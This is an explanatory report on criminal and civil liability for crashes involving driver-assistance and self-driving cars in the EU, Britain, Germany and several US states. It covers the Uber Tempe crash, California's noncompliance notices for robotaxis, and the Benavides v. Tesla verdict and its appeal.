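Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval. In November, Italy became the twelfth of the 27 member states to back the system (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). EU-wide approval requires votes from 15 states with at least 65% of the population between them, so three more small countries might not be enough. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

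EU member states may vote on Tesla's assisted-driving system on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. They discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators disliked the old name. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found the safety evidence thinner than Tesla claims. A yes vote would let more people use the system, but they would remain the drivers.

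Criminal courts treat drivers the same way. In December 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated driving system was a prototype that still needed a person to watch the road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, had that job, so her role was much like that of a driver using driver assistance.

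The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | the sensors detected Herzberg, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between other categories |
| 1.2 seconds | the software recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms |
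| 0.2 seconds | the car sounded a warning and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel, which switched the system off |

Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and it kept the Volvo's own emergency braking turned off whenever the software was driving. It had also stopped putting a second employee in each car some months before the crash.

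The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. They found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little to prevent the inattention that sets in when a system usually works. They also mentioned Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. The Board determines the causes of crashes but does not decide whether anyone is criminally guilty.

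The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but her letter did not explain why. A likely difficulty was that many people had made the decisions that led to the death, and a homicide charge requires more than a poor safety culture.

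A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Police records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme, but her lawyers said she had been checking work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Because of Vasquez's plea, no jury weighed her inattention against Uber's design choices. The result doesn't seem like a fair division of blame. Vasquez neglected a clear duty, but Uber had given one person a monotonous job and removed two of the safeguards that could have made up for a lapse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over.

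### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. The user-in-charge is the person who could take over but is not driving while the automated system is on. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so they get no fine or penalty points if it speeds, jumps a red light or fails to indicate.

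None of this applies yet. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government can't authorise the first car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Its consultation on a draft of that statement closed on 9 September 2026.

For everything other than the way the car drives, the Act treats the user-in-charge as its driver. They must therefore:

- have valid insurance and a driving licence
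- be sober
- wear a seat belt and make sure that children do
- keep the car roadworthy.

It is less clear whether they may hold a phone, and ministers can settle such questions by regulation.

The Act also makes it an offence to switch the system on when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state, for instance because of a bald tyre. If this kills somebody, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

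The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user chooses to leave. It ends if the user tampers with the car so that the system works where the government has not authorised it.

The most important limit on the person's immunity is the takeover request. The car must give the person enough time to prepare and must keep driving safely in the meantime. Once that time runs out, the person is responsible for the driving again, even if they are still reading. But the car must also deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, and if it fails to, the person stays immune for what results from that failure.

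In the motorway example from the previous section, the car hit the works van 13.7 seconds after its takeover request. If the person had ten seconds to respond, their immunity had ended before the crash. But if the car switched itself off and released the brakes just before the impact, that looks like a failure to deal safely with an unresponsive person. The person would then have a good defence to a charge of dangerous driving, though a much weaker one if they had caused the switch-off by grabbing the wheel.

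The logs are valuable to the accused as well as to the police because of the burden of proof. Someone who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. If they argue instead that the car failed to respond safely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

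A driver who does take over also gets some protection. If the system steers towards a barrier and the person takes the wheel too late to avoid it, they commit no offence as long as they drive as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect.

Robotaxi passengers aren't users-in-charge, because they aren't in a position to control the car. A licensed operator must oversee the journey, and the authorised self-driving entity is responsible to the government for how the car drives. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can fine that entity, order it to prevent a repeat or require it to compensate other road users.

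### Germany's technical supervisor

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, by contrast, someone who switches on a level 3 system remains the driver, even while the system is steering. They may look away from the road, but they must stay ready to notice a takeover request and must also take over if the system obviously can no longer handle the driving. German law therefore changes the driver's duties, while the British Act removes liability for the driving itself.

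A driverless vehicle has no driver in this sense. It needs a technical supervisor, a human being who can switch off the system and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously and doesn't steer. Their duties begin when the vehicle contacts them or reports a problem:

- If the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that it can't carry out on its own authority, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, the supervisor must assess it and approve it if the data allow a judgement and it is safe.
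- If the vehicle signals that the system needs to be switched off, they must do so immediately.
- They must assess the vehicle's reports on the condition of its own equipment and take any safety measures needed.
- If the vehicle stops in a safe state, they must contact the passengers at once and take steps to protect traffic.

The keeper has to maintain the vehicle and make sure someone performs these tasks. A robotaxi company therefore can't shift all responsibility to a supervisor by assigning them more vehicles than they can handle.

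If a driverless shuttle runs a red light without first alerting anyone, its supervisor has probably broken no duty, because they had no decision to make. But if the supervisor approves a turn into a street that the video shows is full of children, a prosecutor could charge them with negligent injury. Vehicle keepers must store records of commands sent from outside the vehicle, which would help to tell these cases apart.

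German criminal law applies only to human beings, so a court can't convict a company. Authorities can still fine the company up to 10 million euros if one of its managers intentionally commits a crime in that role, and more if needed to take away the profit from the crime.

### American states: the system, its owner or the person who starts it

In the United States, states set traffic law, and they define "driver" differently, which affects whom, if anyone, a police officer can ticket when a car has no one inside.

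| State | Who is the operator | What this means for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, section 316.85 | "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator" | the passenger is not driving, but software can't pay a fine |
| Texas, section 545.453, enacted in 2017 | "the owner of the automated driving system is considered the operator" | the police have a company to address |
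| California, section 38750 | whoever is in the driver's seat or, if nobody is, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage" | probably the company, though a passenger starts the ride |

Florida's wording protects passengers well but leaves other rules to determine who pays. Texas's approach is clearer, at least when the company running the taxis also owns the driving system. If another company supplies the software, "owner" could need further interpretation, because software companies usually license their products instead of selling them.

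California's 2012 definition of "operator" caused the most confusion. The word "person" can include a company, which seems a more sensible choice of operator than a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. But an ordinary Californian traffic ticket requires the driver's signature. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but didn't issue a ticket, explaining that their ticket books had no box for "robot".

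Parking tickets don't depend on who counts as the driver, because they attach to the vehicle. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026).

### California's notice of noncompliance

The Californian legislature responded to the gap for moving violations with AB 1777, a 2024 law that created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026. A California Assembly briefing paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gives the start date as 1 January. That can't be right, because the law made the notices depend on regulations that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not finalise until 28 April.

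The procedure works as follows:

1. A police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic rule while its automated system is on.
2. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the number plate, and the date, time and place, and leaves the notice in the car where it keeps its registration and insurance documents.
3. The manufacturer, which here means the company holding the permit, must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer has marked it as urgent because the driving could have injured someone, the deadline is 24 hours.
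4. The DMV reviews the incident and can ask for data and for video of the police stop.

The notice goes to the manufacturer because that company can correct the car's behaviour, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Headlines such as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* are slightly misleading, since the notice carries no fine. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, reproduced by Public.Law, the notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

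Land Line, a trade magazine for truckers, reports criticism that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass it on to the DMV. The second omission is more worrying because the statute relies on the company to report a complaint about itself, and the notice may sit in an empty car until a cleaner finds it. Police could avoid this problem by sending the DMV a copy directly.

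The April regulations narrow the first gap. They let the DMV respond to a pattern of violations by restricting a company's fleet size, area or hours, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

The DMV does not seem to have published a count of the notices issued since July, so it is hard to judge how well they work. Since 26 August, companies have also had to send the DMV monthly reports on events such as cars stranded in traffic, according to a California DMV memo. In its most visible action since then, the DMV acted through Waymo's permit rather than a notice. On 11 November it barred Waymo from freeways after repeated incursions into construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. That article does not mention a notice of noncompliance.

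From 2028, another law, SB 1246, will let local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### When nobody is punished

Many people find it unjust that a company's car can break the law without anyone being punished. In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) writes that human drivers and driverless cars face "two different legal realities". In one of DeGeurin's examples, as many as five Waymos blocked police and ambulance crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. A person who did that could lose their licence or go to jail. Punishment also expresses that a wrong was serious, and a software update does not replace that for a bereaved family.

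Small fines evidently did not stop Waymo from parking illegally in San Francisco. Its parking tickets there cost it $957,008, an average of about $115 each. It received roughly 350 a month in 2025 and 630 a month in the first half of 2026, though a growing fleet may explain much of the increase. Even the future $10,000 penalty may cost less than keeping enough staff on call to move every stranded car within half an hour.

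One argument against relying on prosecution is that regulators can do more than courts to prevent the next crash. Imprisoning a human driver takes one dangerous person off the road, but a robotaxi's faulty manoeuvre comes from software that the whole fleet shares. Restricting the fleet therefore removes the danger everywhere at once and gives the company a strong financial reason to fix the software. Regulators can also act quickly, whereas the Tempe case took more than five years to end in a sentence of probation. Prosecutors would often struggle to find a guilty individual, because an engineer who wrote a reasonable rule for ordinary traffic did not decide to run a particular red light.

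This argument holds only if regulators use their powers. Before the new regulations, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California Assembly. When Cruise cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet because its only formal option was to take away the permit. The graduated restrictions should make it easier for the DMV to act early.

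Permits and larger fines therefore seem the better response to ordinary driving errors. They work much less well when someone hides a known danger, because the regulator then bases its decisions on false information. Under the British Act, companies face the harshest penalties for this kind of deception. A company that gives the government false or incomplete safety information commits a crime, and so can the person it has nominated as responsible for that information, or a senior manager who went along with the deception. If the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of crash, and such a crash then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence rises from 5 to 14 years in prison.

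Such a law might not have led to charges against anyone at Uber, whose failures in Tempe were mostly in design and supervision. But it would at least direct prosecutors to managers who knew about a danger, as well as to the employee in the driver's seat.

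## Bringing a compensation claim in the United States

A cyclist injured by a robotaxi needs a settlement or a civil judgment to get their hospital bills paid, even if the fleet is restricted. The outcome depends mainly on state law. Someone injured in Florida or California generally has two years to sue for negligence.

### The claims a victim can bring

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty |
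|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by a driver | the person supervising driver assistance | carelessness that caused the injury | the driver may have little money or insurance |
| Negligence by an operator | the robotaxi company | carelessness in, for example, maintenance, remote assistance or the decision to drive in fog | the company holds the evidence |
| Design defect | the manufacturer | an unreasonably dangerous design that was a substantial cause of the injury | experts and data are expensive |
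| Failure to warn | the manufacturer | an inadequate warning about a danger that was not obvious, and that the inadequacy caused the injury | many users never read warnings |
| Misrepresentation | the company that made the claim | a false statement on which the victim justifiably relied | a bystander has usually relied on nothing |

A victim can bring several of these claims together. Negligence is the simplest claim if a driver was looking at a phone. A robotaxi company is also liable for its employees' carelessness at work, such as a remote assistant approving a dangerous turn. In California, the company probably owes its passengers more than ordinary care, because state law requires "utmost care" from anyone who carries people for payment. If the software misjudged a situation and no employee made an identifiable mistake, the victim usually has to rely on product liability.

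The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous.

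A robotaxi that drives into a stationary fire engine in daylight would probably fail the first test. The second test is better suited to harder design choices, such as how readily a car should brake for something that may be only a shadow. California uses similar tests, but its version of the second is more favorable to victims. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

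Claiming a manufacturing defect rarely helps when the fault is in the software. A single product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from its intended design, as a car with a badly welded brake pipe does, but a faulty program is normally the same in every car.

### Why claims about software are expensive

A victim suing over a design defect in Florida needs expert testimony. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the leading case on Tesla's Autopilot, the plaintiffs relied on two experts, and the judge examined their opinions before letting the jury hear them. Tesla's expert ran night-time tests in which a robot drove cars towards a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, to show that no manufacturer's system in 2019 could have avoided the crash. The judge excluded other tests, run in daylight, partly because the cars were travelling nearly 40 mph slower than the Tesla in the crash. The case took more than four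 years from the first filing to the verdict.

Recovering crash data adds to the cost, as it did when the Benavides plaintiffs needed a hacker to find theirs.

Plaintiffs' lawyers in the United States usually advance the costs of a defect claim and take a share of any award, so a claim is realistic after a death or a brain injury, but hardly for a broken wrist with damages of $40,000.

In Florida, if a product malfunctions during normal use, a jury may infer that it was defective without knowing exactly which part failed. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. The same inference could help someone whose car suddenly steered into a wall. It would be less useful to a cyclist whom a car failed to recognise at dusk, because the two sides would first have to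 argue about what the system should normally detect.

### Judging the computer as a careful driver

Law professor William Widen and safety expert Philip Koopman propose treating an automated driving system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a competent human. The manufacturer would be liable if the system drove in a way that would be negligent for a person. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light would then have to prove that the light was red, but would not need an expert to find the error in the code.

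In 2018, a motorcyclist sued General Motors over a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, but the parties settled before a court could decide what that meant.

A common objection is that a machine may be safer than people overall and still make a few mistakes that no person would make. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would judge the design by its performance across the whole fleet. He argues that a manufacturer would largely satisfy its duty if testing showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it warned about the remaining risk. But the victim of a plain driving error might then get nothing because the same software had driven well elsewhere, even though courts do not excuse a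 human driver for running a red light just because that driver has gone 20 years without an accident.

Another objection is that the human standard could be too low. A careful person may be unable to see a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, but a car with lidar should detect one. The proposal works best as a minimum standard for ordinary driving errors, with design-defect claims still available when a system should have done better than a person. The proposal would also make small claims affordable, unlike a standard based on fleet statistics.

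### The driver in Benavides v. Tesla

Compensation claims involving driver assistance are harder, because the human driver can also be blamed. George McGee, the driver in the 2019 Key Largo crash, was talking to an airline on his phone when he dropped it and bent down, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

McGee had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He ran a stop sign and a flashing red light. The Tesla neither warned him nor braked before it pushed the parked Tahoe into the two victims, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later acknowledged that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

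In the three months he had owned the car, the driver had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts", which disabled the system after repeated inattention. He often cleared them by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design and marketing had encouraged this trust. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, and that he had overridden the system's control of speed by pressing the accelerator. The two sides disputed which of Autopilot's functions were still working.

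### The claims that reached the jury

Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider two claims: defective design and failure to warn.

The design claim rested mainly on two alleged defects. Drivers could switch on Autopilot on a two-lane country road, although the manual said its steering function was only for motorways and similar roads. The car also did too little to keep them attentive. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three strikeouts. Tesla replied that McGee could have dropped his phone in any car, and both experts conceded this. The judge held that a crash can have more than one legal cause, so the jury could find that McGee and Tesla had both contributed substantially.

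Tesla argued that drivers didn't need a warning because everybody knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Bloom instead asked whether people knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. The name and Tesla's publicity could suggest that it was safe. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention but did not mention death or injury. The manual did, in wording the judge found clear. McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat the claim, but the plaintiffs argued that an electronic manual on the car's touchscreen was too hard to use.

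The judge dismissed the other two claims, which alleged a manufacturing defect and misrepresentation. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, although they suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. The misrepresentation claim failed because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said.

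That last ruling seriously limits claims by pedestrians and cyclists. Although an advertisement may persuade a driver to look away, the person the car hits cannot sue for misrepresentation in Florida based on what the driver believed. The advertisement can still support the other claims. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, considers the marketing evidence central to the punitive damages, the money awarded to punish Tesla.

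The two sides also disputed evidence of other Autopilot crashes. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* reports that the court rejected Tesla's attempt to exclude it, while WSHB says the judge admitted only a small set of similar crashes. WSHB's account is more precise, and both can be true if the judge rejected a complete ban but still excluded some crashes. Hanson Bridgett adds that the court criticised the plaintiffs for taking some of Elon Musk's statements out of context.

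### The verdict and its arithmetic

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million.

| | Total compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Together | $129 million | $42.57 million |

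The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $242.57 million. McGee's share of the compensatory damages was $86.43 million, but the plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla, and he had already settled with them for an undisclosed sum.

To award punitive damages, the jury needed "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard than for compensation. It could also consider Tesla's wealth. Hanson Bridgett calculates that the $200 million award was 0.0002% of the company's value of about $1 trillion. The correct figure is 0.02%, which still supports the firm's point that the award could hardly ruin Tesla. But the US Supreme Court has held that a defendant's wealth can't justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

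Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It wanted total compensation capped at $69 million, which would have made its 33% share about $22.8 million. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers feared liability in future cases even when a driver had acted recklessly.

The judge refused in a decision published on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

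### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with insurers and other business groups, challenges the whole verdict. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise, addresses only the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

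The plaintiffs had answered most of these arguments in the trial court:

| Issue | Briefs for Tesla | Plaintiffs' position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | limits on where Autopilot works, camera monitoring of drivers and braking for objects outside the lane were not standard in 2019 | General Motors already limited its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and federal crash investigators had recommended such limits in 2017 |
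| Cause | a reckless driver caused the crash, and no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it | manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, which Autopilot encouraged |
| Warnings | the danger of not watching the road is obvious | the danger of trusting Autopilot was not obvious, and the manual was hard to use |
| Punishment | Tesla met industry standards and warned drivers | Tesla put a defective system on the road before it was safe |
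| Amount | three times Tesla's own share of the compensation at most | the limit should be based on the full $129 million |

The plaintiffs' strongest design argument is that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot works. Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it, and Super Cruise shows that such a limit was possible. The Chamber can still argue that ordinary buyers did not expect one. The Chamber's argument about braking is stronger, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

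The Chamber also warns that juries judge old products by later standards, and that a company could reduce its liability by leaving out driver assistance. This concern is fair for features that were experimental, but less persuasive for a restriction that a competitor already sold. The brief states that McGee overrode every safety feature, although the parties disputed which were still active.

The court could set aside the verdict even if it accepts one of the plaintiffs' theories. After the trial, Tesla argued that it deserves a new one if even one of the theories on which the judge instructed the jury lacks support in the evidence.

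The punitive damages look more vulnerable. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions. Judge Bloom treated *Banner* as different because it concerned what the plaintiff could plead before trial. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the *Banner* plaintiff had already finished gathering evidence. The *Benavides* plaintiffs, however, have a full trial record, including evidence that Tesla logged McGee's misuse but did not significantly restrict him.

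Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The award would comply if the cap were based on the full $129 million, which would make it $387 million, but the cap would be only $127.71 million if it were based on Tesla's share. The Chamber gives the example of a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss, which would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages if the cap were based on the full loss. In a 2023 tobacco case, Florida's Supreme Court used the defendant's reduced share when it considered whether an award was excessive, an approach that favours Tesla. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on an agreement it says the parties made before the trial.

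The US Constitution may limit punitive damages to an even lower amount. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages should perhaps be no higher than the compensation.

| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
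| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | none | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | none | none | none |

An Eleventh Circuit ruling would guide federal judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but Florida's own courts ultimately decide what the state's product liability law means.

### Settlements and the lack of precedents

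Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. In June 2026, it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 pedestrian death in Arizona that involved Full Self-Driving (Chen, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*).

In September, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at 70 mph. He had switched on Autopilot about 12 minutes before the crash. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the terms are confidential. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims based on Musk's statements. Mendoza was the driver, so his family could argue that he had relied on Tesla's publicity, an argument the Benavides plaintiffs could not make. A trial might have clarified how much a company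 must promise in its advertising before it is liable for a driver's misplaced trust.

Buyers who want their money back face a similar problem of proof. Tesla argued that buyers should not be allowed to sue as a class over its self-driving claims because there was no evidence that every buyer had seen the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The federal appeals court for the western states then decertified the class, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports. Buyers can still sue individually, but few will do so over the price of an optional feature.

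No American court appears to have ordered a robotaxi operator to pay for an injury after a full trial. The best-known claim was settled in 2024, when Cruise paid a pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. A human driver had knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along a San Francisco street.

A settlement can be the better choice for a victim who needs money for treatment and can't wait years for an appeal. But it sets no precedent and doesn't establish whether the design was defective. If the terms are secret, the next victim doesn't know what a similar claim is worth. The cases that reach a verdict may also be unrepresentative, because a company can settle those it expects to lose. Marquette notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, and settled another case just before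 trial.

### The common example in California and Florida

In the invented crash, the cyclist loses $1,000,000 and is 20% to blame. Both states reduce the award by 20%, but they differ in who bears the risk that one defendant can't pay.

Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share. In California, a defendant may have to pay all of the victim's economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the non-economic loss, such as pain. Assume that $600,000 of the cyclist's loss is economic and $400,000 is not, and that the injury is permanent. (Florida restricts claims for pain after less serious road injuries.)

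| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: robotaxi 80% to blame | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Version B: driver and manufacturer both pay | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Version B: only the driver can pay | $720,000 | $600,000 |
| Version B: only the manufacturer can pay | $560,000 | $200,000 |

In the last Californian figure, the economic loss is $480,000 after the 20% reduction, and the manufacturer may have to pay all of it. It also owes 20% of the $400,000 for pain, or $80,000. It can then try to recover part of the money from the driver.

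This situation is quite realistic, because California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for one injured person, and Florida doesn't require most drivers to insure against injuring others at all. In version B, a Florida cyclist hit by an uninsured driver might collect $200,000, but only after winning an expensive defect claim. Someone injured by a robotaxi is better protected, because California requires the robotaxi's developer to show that it can pay $5 million, and Florida requires a robotaxi service to carry at least $1 million in cover.

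The cyclist's own share of blame can make a larger difference. Since 2023, Florida has barred most claims by people who are more than 50% responsible for their own injury. If the cyclist in version A were 51% to blame, the robotaxi company would owe $490,000 in California and nothing in Florida. Video showing whether the cyclist had lights could therefore decide the claim.

California's rule might not have helped much in Benavides. The parents' $59 million was for their pain and suffering, and in California, too, each defendant pays only its own share of such damages.

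### Arbitration clauses for riders

A passenger may be unable to sue in court because ride-hailing terms often require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case without a jury. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce these arbitration clauses if the passenger validly accepted them. A cyclist or pedestrian has not agreed to such a clause and can still sue.

Arbitration clauses can apply to a crash even if the terms were accepted while using a different service. In 2024, a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's injury claim against Uber to arbitration after a crash during a ride, because their daughter had accepted the updated terms on her mother's phone while ordering food. Robotaxi companies could rely on the same reasoning. A guest who never opened the app has a better chance of staying in court, though the company may argue that the person who booked the ride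 accepted the terms on the guest's behalf.

Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, which may suit a passenger with a sprained neck. It has serious drawbacks for a defect claim, because the passenger usually has less power to demand internal documents, the hearing is private, and the decision doesn't bind anyone else. Car buyers may also want to check their contracts for an arbitration clause. Tesla's standard purchase agreement has one, which a buyer can reject by writing to the company within 30 days.

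### Bills that would change these claims

Under current federal law, a manufacturer that complies with a federal vehicle safety standard can still be liable under common law, the judge-made law behind most negligence and defect claims. But a claim can fail if it conflicts with the purpose of a federal rule. In 2000, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately given manufacturers a choice.

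Congress has tried several times to pass a general law on automated vehicles. In 2017, the House of Representatives approved a bill that preserved common-law claims, but the Senate's version failed in 2018, partly because of a dispute over arbitration clauses. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would again limit the states' power to regulate automated vehicles, but it does not appear to have become law. Its wording on common-law claims matters more to victims than its limits on state regulators, because a ban on state "requirements" can also block lawsuits unless Congress clearly exempts them. A separate bill to ban compulsory arbitration for consumers passed the House in 2022 but has not become law.

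States can also change the rules. Michigan requires manufacturers that run certain automated fleets to assume liability when the driving system is at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out which company to sue. Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would instead have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek. Even if the Benavides verdict survives the appeal, Florida's legislature could make similar claims harder to bring after later crashes.

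## Compensation in Germany and Britain, where the keeper or insurer pays first

In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for almost any injury it causes, and the keeper's insurer pays. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't need to work out whether the driver or the software made the mistake. Britain has a similar rule, but only for vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. In both countries, the victim can be paid before any dispute about faulty software is settled.

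### The keeper's liability in Germany

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) makes the keeper pay if the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The victim must show the damage and its connection with the vehicle's operation. The keeper is liable whether a person or a computer was steering, and whether or not the keeper was in the car.

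The keeper's main defence is force majeure, which German courts reserve for outside events that nobody could foresee or prevent even with extreme care, such as a sudden landslide. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, technical defects and errors by the automated system generally don't qualify because they are part of the risk of running a vehicle. The keeper therefore remains liable even for an unforeseeable software failure.

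Liability is less clear if a hacker takes control of the car. The attack comes from outside, but the Act requires manufacturers to secure driverless vehicles against attacks, so a keeper would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. The keeper might instead rely on the rule for joyriders, under which someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's carelessness made that use possible. That would be bad for the victim, who may never find out who the hacker was.

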